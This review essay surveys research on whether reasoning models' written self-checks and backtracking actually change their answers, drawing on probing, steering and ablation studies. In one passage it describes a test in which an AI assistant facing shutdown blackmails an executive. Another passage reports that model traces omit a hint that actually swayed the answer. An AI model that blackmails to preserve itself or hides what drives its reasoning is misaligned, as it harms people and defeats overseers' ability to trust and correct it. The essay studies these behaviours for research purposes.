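Some of the larger gains may be measurement errors. If the extractor misreads a correct first answer, the model will seem to have corrected a mistake. The gains are largest on MATH500 and Olympiad Bench, where some answers are fractions or formulas, which are easier to misread than the whole-number answers on AIME.

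Stopping the model early avoids that problem. Kang and colleagues trained a small detector to recognise candidate answers as Qwen3-8B wrote them, then ended the reasoning at the first one. This saved 30% of the tokens but lowered average accuracy from 84.7% to 80.9%, which means a quarter more wrong answers. The 3.8-point loss is close to the 3.5 points that checking had appeared to add. On MATH500 the loss was 3.0 points, against an apparent gain of 5.2, so at least some of those corrections were probably real. On AIME 2024, however, stopping early lowered accuracy by 4.2 points, although checking had appeared to add only 0.4. The detector may sometimes have stopped the model at a line that wasn't an answer.

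The researchers also tried a less strict version, in which a second small model predicted from the question alone whether further checking was likely to help. If it predicted that checking would help, the main model could continue to its third candidate. This saved 24.5% of the tokens for a loss of 2.9 points.

### Checks along the way

Models might correct themselves more often before their first full answer. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) included these earlier corrections by using GPT-5 to label every step in traces from four open-weight models. A "recheck" was any step that verified an earlier result, including an intermediate one like the sale price of the coat. Between 85% and 95% of rechecks confirmed the earlier result. The other 5% to 15% may have corrected something, a small share but well above the 2% for finished answers.

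How often a recheck finds or fixes an error depends on which rechecks researchers collect. For a later experiment, Long and colleagues assembled 10,000 rechecks from older contest problems, and about 30% of them had done so.

The researchers then used their collection of rechecks to decide which new ones to skip. When a model began a recheck, a program looked up 30 similar ones. If more than 80% of those had changed nothing, it inserted a sentence telling the model to move on. Averaged over five maths sets, accuracy rose by about half a point in two models and fell by 0.9 points in the third. When the researchers stopped every recheck instead, accuracy fell by 1.4 to 2.5 points on average, and by about 4 points on AIME 2025 in two of the three models. A minority of the checks therefore seems to have produced most of the benefit, and the type of calculation gave some indication of which ones.

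Both groups found that models often check more on easier problems. Magistral Small, for example, stated 9.3 candidate answers per problem on MATH500 and 3.9 on AIME 2024. Two of the eight models that Kang and colleagues tested checked more on harder problems.

### One answer, stated eight times

Similar repetition appears outside maths. In *On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) examined more than 9,000 responses from three open-weight, 32-billion-parameter models (Olmo 3, Qwen3 and a version of Qwen trained on R1's output). The questions ranged from primary-school arithmetic to graduate-level science. The models proposed an answer about eight times per response on average, but about 87% of the responses contained only one distinct answer.

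The average of eight proposals includes responses in which the answer changed, which were longer. Responses with a single answer contained 4.7 to 8.6 proposals, depending on the model, while those with three or more different answers contained 17 to 27. Two consecutive sentences stating the same answer also count as two proposals, so a response with eight proposals doesn't necessarily contain seven checks.

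A word such as "wait", "but" or "hmm" came directly after 52% to 62% of the answers the models proposed before their last one, but after fewer than 2% of the last ones. So a "wait" after an answer was a strong sign that the model would keep writing, but a weak sign that it would end up with a different answer. In the same study, strengthening an internal activation pattern linked to stated confidence made the models propose fewer further answers.

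Olmo changed its answer less often on the hardest maths than on the science questions. About 95% of its responses on AIME 2026 contained only one answer, compared with 79% on the science questions. The science questions were multiple choice, so the model had other answers in front of it. The AIME figure may also be too high, because the researchers left out responses that ran out of tokens before reaching a final answer.

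### Training on more reflection

Models trained on traces full of checks do better, which is odd if most checks change nothing. To investigate this, Kang and colleagues took correct traces that stated the right answer more than six times and cut them off at the first statement, the second, and so on up to the sixth. They trained Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on each version, keeping the total amount of text the same.

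Models trained on the longest version of Qwen3-8B's traces scored about 4 points higher than those trained on the shortest, but 3.75 of those points came from better first answers and only 0.3 from later changes. With R1's traces, later changes contributed more, at 1.15 of 3.8 points. The researchers suggest that the extra passages show a model several ways to reach the same answer, which helps it find its own way on the first attempt.

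They also varied the share of training traces in which a wrong answer became right, from none to all. This had no consistent effect on accuracy or on how often the trained models followed a wrong answer with a right one, which stayed at about 4% to 6%. Training on examples of successful correction did not teach these models to correct themselves. Reinforcement learning also did little to improve correction. In two pairs of models compared before and after it, first answers improved by 4.6 and 7.7 points, while the contribution of later checks grew by 0.3 points or less.

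A model that writes a lot of self-correction may therefore be more accurate than one that writes little, even if the self-correction itself does almost nothing to improve its answers. This could help explain why users associate self-correction with accuracy.

### Taking away the word "wait"

Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, stopped models from writing the words that usually introduce a check. They drew up a list from 32 runs of QwQ-32B, including "wait", "hmm", "alternatively", "but", "check" and "maybe". Each time the model was about to choose its next token, they lowered the scores of those words so far that it would almost never pick them. The table gives accuracy before and after, with the reduction in length in brackets:

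| Model | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 91.3% → 95.5% (30%) | 73.3% → 71.3% (16%) | 66.7% → 68.0% (31%) |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 90.0% → 96.0% (28%) | 70.0% → 69.3% (26%) | 59.3% → 62.7% (23%) |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.5% → 96.7% (13%) | 81.3% → 83.3% (16%) | 66.7% → 64.4% (14%) |

The traces became much shorter, with no consistent change in accuracy. The small differences in accuracy mean little, because with 30 AIME problems and five runs, two percentage points is only three answers out of 150. Some of the gains may also come from the scoring, which counted a trace as wrong if it reached 32,768 tokens before finishing. Shorter traces are less likely to hit that limit.

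The method lowered accuracy in some other tests. On EMMA-mini, a test of reasoning about images, Kimi-VL's accuracy fell from 34.8% to 27.5%. Three smaller Qwen3 models, trained to reason by imitating larger ones, lost more accuracy as the maths got harder, dropping more than 5 points on AIME 2024 and more than 12 on AIME 2025. *When Is Thinking Enough?* (2026) also warns that banning all such words can disrupt reasoning.

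Those losses may not come from missing checks. When Long and colleagues stopped all rechecks in Qwen3-8B, one of the three smaller models, but left its vocabulary alone, it lost only about 1 point on AIME 2025. Banning "but", "another" and "alternatively" also makes it harder for a model to change its approach, and changing approach may matter more than repeating a calculation.

Attempts to repeat the experiment on small models gave mixed results. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) reports that discouraging eight such words in a model with 1.5 billion parameters saved about 1,000 tokens per response with little loss of accuracy. It also reports that inserting a single "wait" could make another "wait" about a hundred times as likely soon afterwards. Some "waits" may therefore result from earlier ones rather than from new doubts.

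Yu, Nakanishi and Cheng (2026), in *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning*, tested a longer list of words on that model and on a version with 7 billion parameters. Banning the words raised the larger model's accuracy on two tests of general reasoning and knowledge, but slightly lowered both models' accuracy on primary-school maths. On AIME 2024, the smaller model's accuracy fell from 15.1% to 10.1% when the words were banned, and to 6.7% when the researchers instead asked it to avoid them.

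These results are hard to interpret because the later study limited traces to 4,096 tokens. Without any ban, the larger model scored 21.6% on AIME 2024. It scored 52.1% in the tests by Kang and colleagues, where it wrote about 7,300 tokens on average before stating its first answer. Under the 4,096-token limit, many traces probably ended before the model had an answer to check, so anything that shortened them could have improved accuracy.

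Yu and colleagues also found that banning random words, or ordinary words that were just as common, generally did more harm than banning hesitation words. The models also kept checking without the hesitation words. In one trace, the model wrote that there must be a mistake in its understanding, reread the problem and revised its solution. The experiments show that models can often do without these words, but not that they can do without checking. A trace with no "wait" in it may still contain real checks.

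### Checks that can run the code

The largest gains from checking come from agents, which can test their work instead of just rereading it. Luo and colleagues studied ten agents working through a command line on TerminalBench 2.1, a set of 89 practical computing tasks. Language models read the record of each attempt and marked the point where the agent first had a complete solution. The researchers then replayed the agent's commands up to that point in a fresh environment and ran the official test to see whether the solution was already right before the agent began to check it.

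The agents checked their first complete solution 99.5% of the time. Accuracy rose by an average of 25.4 points between that solution and the final one, and by at least 14.6 points for every agent. The agents got error messages and test results from the command line, so this isn't intrinsic self-correction. That feedback probably explains much of the difference from the one to four points in maths.

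Even so, the agents' checks found a fault in only 61% of the wrong solutions, and the agents repaired only 49% of those. Repair rates ranged from 24% to 76% between agents and correlated almost perfectly with final accuracy (0.98). The agents all checked nearly every time, so how often they checked couldn't explain the differences.

Luo and colleagues did improve correction through training. They had three smaller Qwen3.5 models produce first solutions, had a stronger model check and repair them, and trained the smaller models on those checks and repairs. The average net gain from checking rose from 19.7 to 27.0 points. This may have worked when training on corrective maths traces did not because the smaller models were learning from repairs to their own mistakes, with test results to guide them.

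### The audit argument

A check that confirms a right answer can still be useful. Like an audit that finds nothing wrong, it can give people reason to trust the result, provided that it would have found a serious error. A model that was right 95% of the time and checked its work perfectly would still confirm 95% of its answers, so a high share of confirmations doesn't show that checking is useless.

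The more wrong answers a check catches, the stronger the evidence that an answer that passes is right. Suppose 70% of a model's answers are right and its checks never flag a right one. If they catch 10% of the wrong answers, a pass raises the chance that an answer is right from 70% to 72%. If they catch 60%, it rises to 85%, and if they catch 95%, to 98%. The text of the check might look the same in all three cases.

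The terminal agents' checks had real but limited diagnostic value. Right solutions passed about 90% of the time and wrong ones nearly 40%, so a pass had a diagnosticity (the ratio of those rates) of about 2.3. But most first solutions were wrong, so a user who accepted one because it had passed the agent's check would have been right only 52% of the time.

The evidence for maths is less direct. In Kang and colleagues' figures, checking reduced the number of wrong answers by between 7% and 19%, averaged over the five problem sets. The models may have detected more errors than they fixed, so the share of errors detected could be higher. But if it is close to those figures, seeing a model confirm its answer should hardly change a reader's confidence.

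Researchers could get better evidence by giving a model answers known to be right or wrong and comparing how often each kind passes its checks. The wrong answers should include the model's own typical mistakes, since planted errors may be easier to spot. Researchers should also remove the check and see whether more errors remain, as Long and colleagues did when they stopped every recheck.

Some recent work has begun to measure this. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) describes a test of whether a model detects and corrects errors as it reasons, and reports that training in verification substantially raised the success rate. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) covers four open-weight models, mostly not built for long reasoning. They mainly failed to notice their errors, and they solved fewer than 40% of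 the problems even when shown where an error was.

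## How can researchers tell a working correction from a performative one?

Researchers can change the text of a correction and see whether the answer changes, infer which answer the model is leaning towards from its internal activity, or alter that activity and see what the model writes. The results so far suggest that backtracking often affects the answer if it comes before the model has settled on one, while checks written after that point often don't. They also suggest that a "wait" can reflect real uncertainty without affecting the answer. All this evidence comes from open-weight models.

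### Three tests on one trace

In the coat trace, the model corrected the discount from 35 to 30. If a researcher changes that 30 to 40, lets the model continue, and the answer changes, the correction mattered in that trace. A change to 121, the total that a discount of 40 should produce, is stronger evidence, because any other wrong answer might only mean that the edit disrupted the model. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) describes a test that uses known targets like this one. If the answer stays at 132, the correction may not have mattered, but the model may also have corrected the error later or worked out the total directly from the question.

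A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict something, such as the model's final answer, from its activations (the numbers inside the network as it processes text). If a probe can predict 132 before the model writes "wait", the repair may have come too late to affect the answer. If the prediction changes from 126.50 to 132 at the repair, the text and the internal state changed together. A probe shows what information is present, but not whether the model uses it. A flexible classifier may also learn to do the task itself. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) therefore repeats an older recommendation to compare a probe's accuracy with its accuracy on an equally complex control task.

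The third test is steering. Researchers average a model's activations in each of two situations, such as when it is confident and when it isn't, and call the difference between the averages a direction. They then add the direction to the model's activations, or subtract it, and see whether the model behaves differently. If it does, the direction can control the behaviour, though the model may not normally rely on it.

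### The True Thinking Score

In *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) scored every sentence in a trace by how much it affected the model's final answer, right or wrong. To score a sentence, they cut the trace off just after it, added the words "The final result is", and recorded the probability the model gave its original answer. They then repeated this with the sentence altered, usually by shifting its numbers by up to 3. If the sentence contained no numbers, they deleted it.

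A check usually follows an answer that is already written down, so the model could copy the answer and ignore the check. To allow for this, the researchers make the same comparison again after altering the numbers in all the earlier steps. The True Thinking Score is the average size of the two changes:

score = ½ × (|change with earlier steps intact| + |change with earlier steps altered|)

In the coat trace, altering the line "120 × 1.1 = 132" might lower the probability the model gives to 132 from 98% to 96% when the earlier steps are intact, a change of 0.02. When the earlier steps are also altered, it might lower the probability from 60% to 10%, a change of 0.50. The line's score would be the average of the two changes, 0.26. Because the formula uses only the size of each change, a sentence that leads the model to a wrong answer can score as highly as one that corrects an error.

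Zhao and colleagues call sentences with very low scores "decorative", which is close in meaning to "performative". On MATH, a set of competition maths problems, nearly 60% of the sentences written by Qwen3.6-35B scored 0.005 or less, compared with about 35% for Kimi-K2.6, which has about a trillion parameters, and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Influence was concentrated in a few sentences. In a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen trained on R1's output, only 6.4% of the sentences on AIME problems scored above 0.3.

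Most of the low-scoring sentences were intermediate calculations, but some were self-verification. In one trace, a model calculated the side of an octagon as 4.14 inches. It then wrote "Wait", recalculated the side "more accurately" as 4.1421356, and rounded it to 4.14 again. Every step of that check scored below 0.005. In another trace, Nemotron3-Nano checked some trigonometry, and altering the check changed the model's confidence in its answer by less than one part in a hundred billion, whether or not the earlier steps were left intact.

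The scores do identify text that a model doesn't need. Nemotron3-Super kept most of its accuracy when the researchers deleted the lower-scoring half of its steps and asked it for an answer. Deleting the highest-scoring steps lowered accuracy quickly.

However, the method requires the model to answer immediately after each sentence. Suppose a model writes "Wait, let me try converting to decimal first". If it has to answer before doing the conversion, that sentence can hardly help. The sentence would get a low score even if it led to the right answer forty sentences later.

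### Letting the model continue

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, avoided this problem by letting the model finish. They chose ten MATH problems that a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, trained on R1's output, solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each problem, they took one trace with a right final answer and one with a wrong one. At each sentence, they generated 100 continuations that kept the sentence and 100 in which the model wrote a new one in its place. They discarded cases where the new sentence meant much the same as the original, then measured how far the final answers of the two groups differed.

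By this measure, sentences that set out a plan or managed uncertainty, which includes backtracking, had the most influence. Self-checking sentences, such as "Let me verify", had less. The pattern for planning and uncertainty was similar in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. When the researchers instead forced an immediate answer after each sentence of the Qwen traces, calculations appeared most influential. The model and traces were the same, so the difference came from the choice of test.

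One of the problems, which asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has, shows why. The model first reasoned that each of the five digits takes four binary digits, which makes 20. The correct answer is 19, because the first 6 is 110 in binary, with no leading zero. At sentence 12 the model decided to recheck, and at sentence 13 it began converting the number to decimal. In the continuations, the chance of a right answer had been falling since sentence 6 and rose sharply at sentence 13. Forced answering did not detect this pattern. The model later reached 19, noticed the conflict with 20, rechecked its arithmetic and explained the earlier mistake. Blocking its attention to the decision to recheck particularly affected the sentences in which it noticed and resolved the conflict. This is one of the best-documented examples of a working self-correction.

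A self-correction can influence the rest of a reasoning trace without improving the answer. In one trace about page numbers, the sentence "Wait, that seems quite a large difference" made each of five later checking sentences 25 to 32 percentage points more likely, but the final answer was still wrong.

Bogdan and colleagues also left out everything after the point where more than 98% of continuations gave the same answer. Many confirmatory checks occur after that point, so their results provide little evidence about checks like the one in the octagon trace. Twenty traces on problems of middling difficulty are also a small sample for any claim about backtracking in general.

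### Idle or redundant?

A passage may also look idle because something else in the trace does the same job. Suppose the coat trace had ended with a check that started again from the original price: 150 × 0.8 × 1.1 = 132. If the model had kept the wrong discount of 35, this check would have exposed the mistake. These would be the results of deleting each passage:

| Repair from 35 to 30 | Final check from 150 | Answer |
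|---|---|---|
| Kept | Kept | $132 |
| Deleted | Kept | $132 |
| Kept | Deleted | $132 |
| Deleted | Deleted | $126.50 |

If the model needed only one of two passages, and either would do, a researcher who deleted them one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither had an effect. Deleting an empty "wait" would make no difference, whichever other passages were deleted with it.

The True Thinking Score partly deals with redundancy by altering the earlier steps. But it leaves the question intact, and a model that can solve the problem from the question alone may give the same answer whatever the trace contains. The deletion experiment with Nemotron3-Super is more reassuring because the researchers removed half of the steps at once, so the removed steps couldn't fill in for one another. Some may still have duplicated steps in the half that remained.

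A model may also write a deleted idea again. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, measured this as "resilience", the number of times they had to remove an idea before it stayed out of the rest of the trace. They tested four reasoning models in a fictional scenario where an AI assistant about to be shut down can blackmail the executive responsible. With ordinary removal, all kinds of sentences seemed about equally important. When the researchers counted only continuations in which the idea never came back, sentences that planned the blackmail had a noticeably larger effect, while statements about self-preservation had almost none.

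Macar and colleagues also found that artificial edits can make reasoning look less influential than it is. They inserted sentences expressing doubt, ethical concern and similar thoughts into the traces. Handwritten sentences barely changed the blackmail rate. Sentences with similar meanings that the model itself had generated at that point in the trace had much larger effects, and some eliminated blackmail. Models often ignored or quickly overrode text that didn't fit. A blackmail decision is very different from a maths problem, but the shifted numbers in the True Thinking Score are also artificial edits, so some of the low scores may underestimate a sentence's normal influence.

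### Altered steps on easy and hard questions

A model is more likely to need a written step when the question is hard for that model. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took reasoning traces that had reached the right answer, put an error into one step, cut off the rest and had the model continue. Gemma-2-9B ended on a wrong answer 3.9% of the time on primary-school maths, compared with 22.3% on general-knowledge questions and 40.9% on a harder set of reasoning tasks.

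The kinds of error differed between those sets, so the researchers also made the same kind of numerical change to harder arithmetic. The model ended on a wrong answer 64.5% of the time on those problems. The 40.9% figure is probably too high, because human reviewers found that the scoring program had marked some right answers on the harder tasks as wrong. In a random sample, the reviewers put the rate at 24% for those tasks, 15% for general knowledge and zero for primary-school maths, so the order of the three sets is unchanged.

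Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. A 7-billion-parameter reasoning model trained on R1's output was harder to mislead. It gave wrong answers in 3% to 17% of cases, depending on the question set, and its results tracked difficulty less closely.

On the easy maths, Gemma usually reached the right answer without mentioning the error. Jia and Mu classified 94.5% of the continuations as silent recoveries and 1.6% as open self-correction. So when altering a step leaves the answer unchanged, the answer may not have depended on that step, or the model may have corrected the error without writing the correction down.

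Silent correction was also hard to distinguish from open correction. An AI judge sorted the continuations, and the share of recoveries it called silent ranged from 4% to 89% depending on its instructions. Two human reviewers agreed with each other much more closely, and they found that the original instructions had led the judge to count too many cases as self-correction. Other studies that use an AI judge to find self-correction may have a similar problem.

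### Reading which answer the model is leaning towards

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested two larger models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS-120B. They compared three ways of predicting a model's final choice from part of its trace: a probe, forced answering, and a second model that read only the text. If the probe could predict the choice long before the second model could, they called the reasoning in between performative.

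On general-knowledge questions, the probe was far ahead of the reader. In answering a question about the term "New World Order", R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. The probe had given one option a probability of more than 90% before the reasoning began, and this never changed. On graduate-level science questions, the probe and the reader improved together. The researchers measured the difference between their rates of improvement over the trace, where 0 means the rates were the same. R1 scored 0.417 on general knowledge and 0.012 on science. GPT-OSS scored 0.435 and 0.227, so its reasoning was still partly performative on the science questions.

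The probe passed a basic control. For R1 on general knowledge, its accuracy averaged 88% across the trace, but only 28%, about chance, when the researchers trained it on random labels. It was less accurate on the science questions, at 68% for R1 and 51% for GPT-OSS, so the model may have favored an answer on hard questions that the probe failed to detect. But forced answering, which doesn't depend on the probe, showed the same contrast between easy and hard questions.

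The researchers then asked whether inflection points, their term for backtracking, sudden realisations and reconsiderations, coincide with real changes of belief. They split R1's traces on general-knowledge questions into those where the probe stayed at 90% or above throughout and the rest. Inflection points appeared in 2.0% of steps in the confident traces and 4.5% in the others. For GPT-OSS, the rates were 5.3% and 9.6%.

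The paper's abstract describes inflection points as occurring "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in belief, but the rates support a weaker claim. By those rates, about 15% of R1's inflection points came in traces where the probe's confidence never wavered. Traces in the other group may not contain a shift either, since the probe's confidence could have stayed at 85% throughout. The two groups also come from different questions, and harder questions might prompt both lower confidence and more hesitation words.

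A closer look at timing gave no consistent result. The researchers checked whether inflection points appeared within ten steps of a jump of at least 20 percentage points in the probe's confidence in its favoured answer. On general knowledge questions, R1 was about twice as likely to reconsider after a jump as at other times. This didn't hold on the science questions, GPT-OSS showed a different pattern, and changing the window or the size of the jump changed the findings. Individual traces can still be convincing. On a question about Python, R1 was 90% confident in an answer that suited Python 2. Its reasoning text then stated that the question was about Python 3, and the text and the probe both switched answers.

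Macar and colleagues found further evidence that a model's use of hesitation words depends on what is influencing it. When they added a hint that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer, a 14-billion-parameter model wrote "wait" 30% less often. Many of the traces never mentioned the hint, so someone reading them would have seen a smoother argument without knowing why.

### Steering a model towards its own checks

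Zhao and colleagues used steering to test whether a model could be made to use a sentence that it had been ignoring. They took the average difference in activations between sentences with True Thinking Scores of at least 0.9 and sentences with scores of zero. In one test, they added this direction to an altered sentence that hadn't affected the model's right answer, to see whether the error would now mislead it. In the other, they subtracted the direction from an altered sentence that had misled the model, to see whether it would recover. The table shows how often the answer flipped on MATH, compared with a random direction of the same strength:

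| Model | Made to follow an error: random | Chosen direction | Made to ignore an error: random | Chosen direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.0% | 49.8% | 30.2% | 69.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.0% | 14.0% | 47.9% | 54.2% |
| Nemotron-1.5B | 21.5% | 59.5% | 44.6% | 56.3% |

The effect was large in Qwen and modest in Llama. Random directions also made a model ignore an error 30% to 48% of the time, so this is easy to do by accident. These figures are for whichever layer of the network worked best, so every column looks stronger than it would if the layer had been chosen in advance.

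The researchers then tested cases where earlier errors had misled a model despite a later, correct self-verification. Adding the direction to the self-verification recovered up to about 51% of the right answers. The text therefore already contained useful information that the model could use. This suggests that whether a check works or is merely performative depends on how the model processes it, not on its wording.

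Jia and Mu had much less success with steering. Across 11,556 generations, steering along a single direction never reliably changed whether a model followed an error, and combining eight directions changed only 14 of 57 such cases. The difference in success might be due to method, since Zhao and colleagues steered the activations of one chosen sentence and looked at the answer, while Jia and Mu steered the model as it wrote its continuation.

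### One direction for confidence and backtracking

Cheng and colleagues used steering to find out why models backtrack after proposing an answer. They studied the same three 32-billion-parameter models whose traces had mostly contained only one distinct answer. After an answer in the trace, they added the words "My confidence in this answer, on a scale from 0 to 9, is" and recorded the number the model predicted. They then used the difference between the model's activations in 100 high-confidence cases and 100 low-confidence cases as a confidence direction.

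They then steered the models at new answers and measured both the stated confidence and the chance that the next word would be one such as "wait", "but" or "hmm":

| Model | Backtracking word, confidence lowered | Backtracking word, confidence raised | Stated confidence, lowered | Stated confidence, raised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | +36 points | −22 points | −3.5 | +1.2 |
| Qwen3 | +42 points | −22 points | −3.3 | +1.0 |
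| Qwen trained on R1's output | +40 points | −34 points | −5.2 | +0.9 |

The researchers picked the best version of the direction for each measure, but the versions they extracted from five question sets were very similar. So the word "wait" after an answer is more than a verbal habit, because it has some connection with an internal state that also affects the model's stated confidence.

The connection doesn't work in reverse. Cheng and colleagues built another direction from the difference between answers where the model stopped and answers where it carried on. This direction changed the chance of a backtracking word about as much as the confidence direction did, but moved stated confidence by only 0.3 to 0.6 points. A model can therefore use more or fewer hesitation words while its stated confidence hardly changes, so a "wait" may not express any doubt.

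Using steering to raise confidence after an answer in the middle of a trace also removed about 1,300 tokens and four further proposed answers, while lowering confidence added about 2,500 tokens and nearly five proposed answers. Neither changed accuracy much. The extra checking thus came from lower internal confidence, so a "wait" can express genuine uncertainty and still be performative in the sense that the checking does little to improve the answer.

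Confidence may matter more early in the trace. When the researchers raised it slightly from the beginning, Olmo's accuracy on AIME 2026 fell from 80.8% to 75.8%. When they waited 5,000 tokens before raising it, accuracy was 79.2%. This fits the finding that early changes of course have more influence, but the larger drop amounts to only six of 120 attempts.

Cheng and colleagues do not claim that models normally use the direction as strongly as steering does. Without steering, higher readings on the direction were associated with stopping in Olmo and Qwen3 (rank correlations of 0.49 and 0.64), but not in the model trained on R1's output. Models also sometimes stopped while still unsure, writing phrases such as "Given how much time I have spent".

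### Backtracking without words

Some models reason without writing anything down. Cui and Ye (2026), in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, studied Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter model that passes its internal state through the same layers repeatedly before it answers. Its developers trained it to answer after varying numbers of passes, so the researchers needed no probe to see which answer it would have given after each of 30 passes.

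They used 260 multiple-choice questions, each with the options in 25 different orders. A case counted as backtracking if one option led for at least three passes in a row and a different one later did the same and became the final answer. This happened 32% of the time. For example, on a question about classifying starfish, the model first leaned towards "fish", then switched to "echinoderm".

The cases with backtracking were 34% more accurate, which is probably a relative difference. About 52% of the switches ended on the right answer, so a gap of 34 percentage points would put the other cases at 18%, below the 25% expected from guessing. A relative difference would put them at about 39%.

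In 72% of the switches, the model abandoned the wrong option closest in meaning to the question, which suggests it was moving away from a superficial match. It also explored longer when the wrong options were plausible. But nearly half of the switches ended on a wrong answer, and the accuracy comparison doesn't control for the question.

This seems to conflict with the finding that written changes of course usually go with wrong answers, perhaps because Cui and Ye counted only actual changes of answer. A written shift may change the method but not the answer, or appear in a trace that was already going badly. The questions also differ. A short multiple-choice question with a tempting wrong option gives the model an obvious mistake to correct on a second look, while a long maths problem gives it many more ways to stay wrong. The study shows that models can change their answers without writing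 "wait", but it can't show what written backtracking does in a model that relies on text. Huginn is also small and not very accurate.

### Where the results still pull apart

Most of the other disagreements also arise because the researchers tested different passages on different questions. The octagon check came after the right answer and had nothing to correct, while the recheck in the binary problem came after a wrong answer that the model might otherwise have kept. Zhao and colleagues scored whole traces, while Bogdan and colleagues chose problems that the model often failed and stopped examining its reasoning once it had settled on an answer, so both findings can be true of the same model.

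The findings on model size are harder to reconcile. Zhao and colleagues found that larger models generally wrote fewer decorative steps. Boppana and colleagues found the reverse on general knowledge, where the probe could read the final answer earliest in the largest version of R1. One explanation is that a larger model has memorized more facts, so it can answer such questions before reasoning, but it still has to calculate the answer to a competition problem. The two studies also use different definitions. Boppana and colleagues count reasoning as performative if the probe can already predict the answer, even though later text could still overturn it. When they stopped R1 as soon as the probe was 95% confident, it kept 97% of its accuracy on general knowledge and used 68% fewer tokens. The small loss in accuracy suggests that some of the reasoning that looked performative would have corrected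 a mistake.

No outside group has run these tests on the strongest commercial models of late 2026. If a correction's usefulness depends on how hard the question is for the particular model, a large share of the checking these models write may come after they have settled on an answer, because much of what people ask them will be easy for them. They may still depend heavily on written corrections for problems near the limit of their ability.

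## When do models catch their own errors, and why do they write as if they had?

Models catch their own errors most often when an outside signal, such as a failed test, shows there is one, or when an answer is easy to check. Without such help, ordinary chat models often leave a mistake in their own text that they would correct in a user's. Reasoning models mostly don't have this weakness, at least when tested on errors that researchers insert into their text. Models learn to write "wait", as if they had noticed an error, mainly from training text that already contains the word, and they can come to write it more often without getting better at finding mistakes.

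### Before and after reasoning models

Huang, Chen and colleagues published *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* in 2023, after other researchers had been asking models to criticise and then revise their own answers. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) cites that paper for the finding that models give worse feedback on their own work without "oracle labels", which show them which answers are wrong. These labels indicate that there is an error to find, and they prevent the model from spoiling right answers by exempting those from revision.

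*Illusions of reflection* (Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis, 2025) cites earlier work, including a 2024 survey of the field by Kamoi and colleagues, for the view that many of the gains credited to reflection depended on tests, retrieved documents or explicit error flags. Correction with such help is externally aided rather than intrinsic.

Reinforcement learning has changed part of this. In 2024, Kumar and colleagues published SCoRe, a training method that d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro cite as showing that developers can train models to correct themselves. They add that researchers still need to distinguish learning to correct errors from learning to write as if correcting them. DeepSeek's R1, released in 2025, learned from its own failed attempts as well as its successful ones.

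Outside feedback is still the most dependable way to help models catch their errors. The terminal agents described earlier, which could run their own code, gained far more from checking their work than models that could only reread their maths.

Models also correct their errors more easily when an answer is easier to check than to find. In the number game Countdown, a player might have to combine 25, 30, 3 and 4 to make 32. Finding (30 − 25 + 3) × 4 takes searching, but anyone can confirm it in seconds. A model asked to invent a riddle that nobody has published has no quick check, since it would have to compare the riddle with everything already in print.

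Training on a model's own mistakes may help too, as in the experiment by Luo and colleagues, although test results also guided their models.

### The same error in two places

Tsui tested whether models miss errors because they lack knowledge by putting the same error in two places. In Tsui's example, a user asks for the sum of 1 and 1. In one version, the user's message also gives the answer as 3. In the other, the experimenter writes "The answer is 3" as the start of the model's reply and lets the model continue. The model corrects the user at some length, but when the error is in its own reply, it ends its turn without correcting it. It evidently has the knowledge to correct the error in either place.

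The "blind spot" measures the difference:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's text ÷ accuracy with the error in the user's text)

A model has a blind spot of 75% if it reaches the right answer 80% of the time after a user's error but 20% of the time after its own. Tsui tested models on 286 trivial questions, 1,313 primary-school maths problems with a planted reasoning error, and 448 harder problems with real errors by language models. The average blind spot across 14 open-weight chat models was 64.5%. It was 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4, both since superseded. The test requires writing the start of a model's reply, which outsiders can't do with most commercial models, so few outsiders could repeat it on the strongest models of late 2026.

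Reasoning models had a small blind spot or none. A few even did slightly better with errors in their own text. Tsui also tried adding the single word "Wait" after the planted error in ordinary models. This table gives the share of right answers for some of the pairs:

| Ordinary model and its reasoning counterpart | Ordinary | Ordinary, with "Wait" added | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 56.7% | 90.2% | 90.8% |
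| Phi-4 and Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 32.5% | 70.1% | 70.7% |
| Qwen3-14B, thinking off and on | 11.7% | 86.8% | 84.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off and on | 4.5% | 79.3% | 89.4% |

In the Qwen3 rows, both columns come from the same model, with thinking mode off in one and on in the other. The model could already fix most of the errors, and a single word was enough to trigger the corrections.

These results make "Wait" look more useful than it would be in practice. Every answer in the test is wrong, so a second look can fix an answer but never turn a right answer wrong. Part of the blind spot may also arise because chat models learn to end their turn once they have given an answer, and "Wait" forces them to continue. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the effect of whose text contains the error from the effect of where the error falls in the conversation.

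The effect was also much smaller with errors the models had made themselves. When Tsui took mistakes that a model had left uncorrected and presented them as a user's, the model caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. It may have lacked the knowledge to catch the rest, but whatever the reason, most of a model's own errors are harder for it to catch than a planted 3.

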